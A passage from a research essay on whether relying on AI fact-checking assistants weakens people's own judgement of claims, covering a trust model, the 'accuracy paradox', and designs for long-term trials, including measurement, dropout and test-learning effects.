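Here q is the probability that someone checks the evidence. T is 1 if the task can't be answered by copying the verdict and 0 if it can. The function h, which lies between 0 and 1, falls as people see the AI as more reliable (r) or the check as more effort (e), and rises with their confidence in their own judgement (s). Everyone who answers seriously has to check when T is 1, whatever they think of the AI, but when T is 0, whether they check depends on how much they trust it.

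Trust changes with experience:

r = (κ × r₀ + m) / (κ + n)

where r₀ is the reliability people were told about, m is how many of the n verdicts so far proved right, and κ is how many verdicts' worth of weight they give to what they were told. Take someone who hears that the AI errs one time in five and gives that statement the weight of ten verdicts. Their r starts at 0.80 and reaches 0.94 after 24 correct verdicts in a row. With values from around the middle of the ranges that Trattner simulated, this person would check about 60% of claims at the start and 22% by the end. Someone who thinks the AI never errs would check about 12% throughout.

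The theory therefore predicts that people can learn less from an assistant that seems infallible than from one known to make mistakes, even if a correct explanation follows every verdict. Trattner calls this the "accuracy paradox". In the simulations, people who could copy the verdict did a median of 3.6 points better 90 days later if the assistant had sometimes erred than if it had always been right. These results show what follows from the theory's assumptions and aren't evidence about people. Trattner also chose the parameter ranges partly so that the gains wouldn't be negligible.

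An experiment could refute the theory by giving four groups an AI that is always right. Two groups hear that it never errs, and the other two hear that it errs at a stated rate. In each pair, one group gets a task they can complete by copying the AI's verdict, and the other gets a question they can answer only by checking. Months later, everyone judges new claims without help.

The theory's main prediction is that doubting the AI will help people who could have copied the AI's answers, because it will make them check more. It should make no difference to people who had to check anyway. If doubt helps them too, it must also work in some other way, perhaps by making them read the explanations more closely.

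It is quite possible that the main prediction will fail. Trattner calls it the riskiest of the gains the theory predicts, because warning people about automated aids has protected them less than letting them see the aids fail. The prediction of no difference is harder to test. In the simulations, people who had to check gained only about 0.9 points from doubt, even if it doubled what they learned from each check and explanation. Ruling out a difference of 2 points would take about 530 people per group, and ruling out a difference of 1 point would take about 2,100.

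Everyday fact-checking also differs from the theory's setting because chatbot users rarely get a correct explanation from an independent source afterwards. Trattner says the theory doesn't address what happens to skills people already have. Even a successful test would be more useful for designing lessons with AI than for finding out whether years of asking Grok weaken people's judgement.

### From weeks to years

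A test one or two weeks after practice can't show what happens over a year, but longer follow-ups are feasible, since the Ugandan trials retested people after a year. A long trial of AI fact-checking could recruit people who rarely use chatbots for news, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI assistant, and ask the rest to carry on as before. Everyone would take a test without AI help at the start and every three months afterwards.

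Researchers should give each participant different claims in each test. With five tests, they could prepare five sets of claims and give each set to a fifth of each group every time, so that everyone sees each set once. A change in a group's average score between tests then can't come from one set being harder. Research on misinformation games often lacked such precautions. According to a summary in *Re-examining the bad news game*, the largest study of the game *Bad News*, with about 14,000 players, had no control group and didn't use different news items before and after the game.

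A break from the AI would help researchers distinguish lost skill from a temporary habit. After a year, they could ask a random half of the AI users to stop for a month and test them on the first and last days. Suppose these users start the break 8 points behind people who never had the assistant. If the gap shrinks to 1 point, the AI probably changed their habits, or they relearned quickly. If it stays at 8 points, the case for deskilling is much stronger. The Norwegian colonoscopy study had a similar design, in which doctors lost access to AI.

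Many people won't follow instructions about chatbots for a year, so researchers may have to encourage use instead of assigning it. They could offer a random half of the participants a free subscription and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it. Suppose the offer raises regular use from 20% to 50% and lowers average unaided accuracy by 1.5 points. The estimated effect on the people who became users because of it is

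1.5 / (0.50 − 0.20) = 5 points

This works only if the offer affects skill through fact-checking alone, which wouldn't be true if people also used the subscription for work and had less time to read the news. Encouragement also requires a much larger study. Detecting a 1.5-point difference takes about 11 times as many people as detecting a 5-point difference, or roughly 1,600 per group by the earlier formula.

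Varying the price of help can serve the same purpose. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people asked for help 6.7 times on average when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it cost nearly twice as much, although the difference was statistically weak. A chatbot company could vary how many free checks its users get and study a much larger sample.

Companies also often launch a product in some countries before others. If researchers were already testing people in both groups of countries, they could compare how unaided accuracy changed in each, as Strömberg and colleagues did with students who took up AI at different times. An election in one of the countries could easily distort the comparison, and people still waiting for one chatbot can use another.

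*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) shows that existing records can help measure long-run effects on skill. It used data from a commercial mathematics platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems more suited to AI with those less suited, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students spent less time on the problems that AI could do. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, they did worse on later supervised tests, while unsupervised scores rose. News apps have no supervised tests, so a chatbot company would have to add them.

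### Recording what people check

If researchers tell people which claims to judge, they can't measure whether those people would have noticed the suspect ones on their own. To measure that, they could put true and false posts into an imitation news feed, let people read as they liked, and record which posts they looked into. Artemenko, Koltsova and Terpilovskii did something similar in *User-Driven Fact-Checking Behavior, Motivational Barriers and Expertise Asymmetry in Health Communication* (2026). They had 1,843 people judge health statements and used indirect signs in their behaviour to detect when someone had checked a statement elsewhere of their own accord.

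Churina and colleagues didn't log which sources people consulted when they searched for themselves, so nobody knows whether those people did so well because they searched skilfully or because they asked another chatbot. Logs would have helped explain the result, though people don't always read the pages they open.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the share of time people spent working on their own before asking for help predicted their later performance better than the number of requests they made. This is only a correlation, but a fact-checking study could easily record whether users had formed a view before asking the AI, which may be more informative than how many questions they asked.

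Researchers who sort chat logs automatically should check the results against human judgement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a pilot in which two people classified the thinking involved in work tasks and agreed well with each other (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A shortcut based on the leading verb in each description agreed with them much less (0.49). Rani and colleagues' keyword counts may have had the same weakness. Linking private chats to test scores requires users' consent and limits on how long anyone keeps the data.

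Researchers should report both sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) for the tests, and say what a positive c means. In *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, a positive c means a tendency to answer "false", which is the opposite of the convention used here.

Both measures need many claims. Someone who gets 70% right on eight true and eight false claims has a d′ of about 1.05, but the 95% range for that person runs from about −0.2 to 2.3. Averages over hundreds of people are much more precise, though very short tests can distort them. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* used four true items and only two false ones, and reports a d′ of 0.33, whereas the group's average rates give about 0.74. The difference is probably because a perfect score on two items makes d′ infinite, and the usual correction for this shifts d′ towards zero. Fitting one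 statistical model to everybody's answers avoids much of this problem.

### Other AI, old claims, dropout and tests that teach

In a long study, people in the comparison group will probably use AI on their own. If half of them use it as much as the AI group does, a true 5-point effect will look like 2.5 points, and the study will need four times as many people to detect it. Asking them to use ordinary search may not help much, since Google now has an AI mode. Researchers could pay people to install software that records their AI use, and supervise at least some of the tests. They should still compare the groups as originally assigned, because people who avoid AI for a year are unlikely to be typical.

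Test claims can also become easier or outdated during a long study. A rumour that few people can judge in March may be well known by September because fact-checkers have covered it, and a true statement about who runs a ministry can become false when the minister changes. Fakes can also become more convincing, so everyone's accuracy may fall without anyone losing skill. Researchers can avoid these problems by comparing groups on the same claims on the same day, but not by measuring each person's change over the year. Using new claims in each round would keep the test realistic, and researchers could measure their difficulty on a separate sample. The assistant will change as well, so researchers need to record which version people used.

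A fixed, validated test such as *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* makes results easier to compare, and MIST scores distrust and gullibility separately from discernment. But repeating the same items every few months would make them familiar, and people tend to believe statements more when they have seen them before. Rotating the items reduces this problem, but they can still become outdated.

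Dropout can create a false effect or hide a real one. Suppose 80% of each group returns after a year, with accuracy of 70% in the AI group and 75% in the comparison group. The 5-point gap would disappear if the missing AI users would have averaged 80% and the missing people in the comparison group 60%, since both full groups would then average 72%. Dropouts are unlikely to differ that much in opposite directions, but the risk grows as more people leave. Unaided work may also drive people away. In Churina and colleagues' study, the group that had searched for themselves rated their follow-up session 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.7 across the whole study, and had the most dropout. Paying people well for the final test and following up a random sample of those who leave would probably help more than statistical corrections afterwards.

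Finally, taking the tests can improve the skill they measure. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, found that testing people right after a lesson on misinformation strengthened their memory of the lesson. Their two experiments, with 503 and 673 people, used a video and a game. In a year-long study of AI fact-checkers, five tests of 16 claims each would have every participant judge 80 claims unaided. That is useful practice for someone who otherwise asks a chatbot about everything, so frequent testing could hide the loss of skill the study is meant to detect.

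Testing a random part of each group only at the end would show whether repeated tests protect AI users' skill. The tests are protective if AI users do worse relative to the comparison group among people tested once than among people tested five times. Withholding the right answers until the end would reduce what people learn from the tests, but it would leave some of them believing false claims for months. Trattner advises correcting harmful claims promptly and in the same way for every group, and counting the correction as part of what people experienced.
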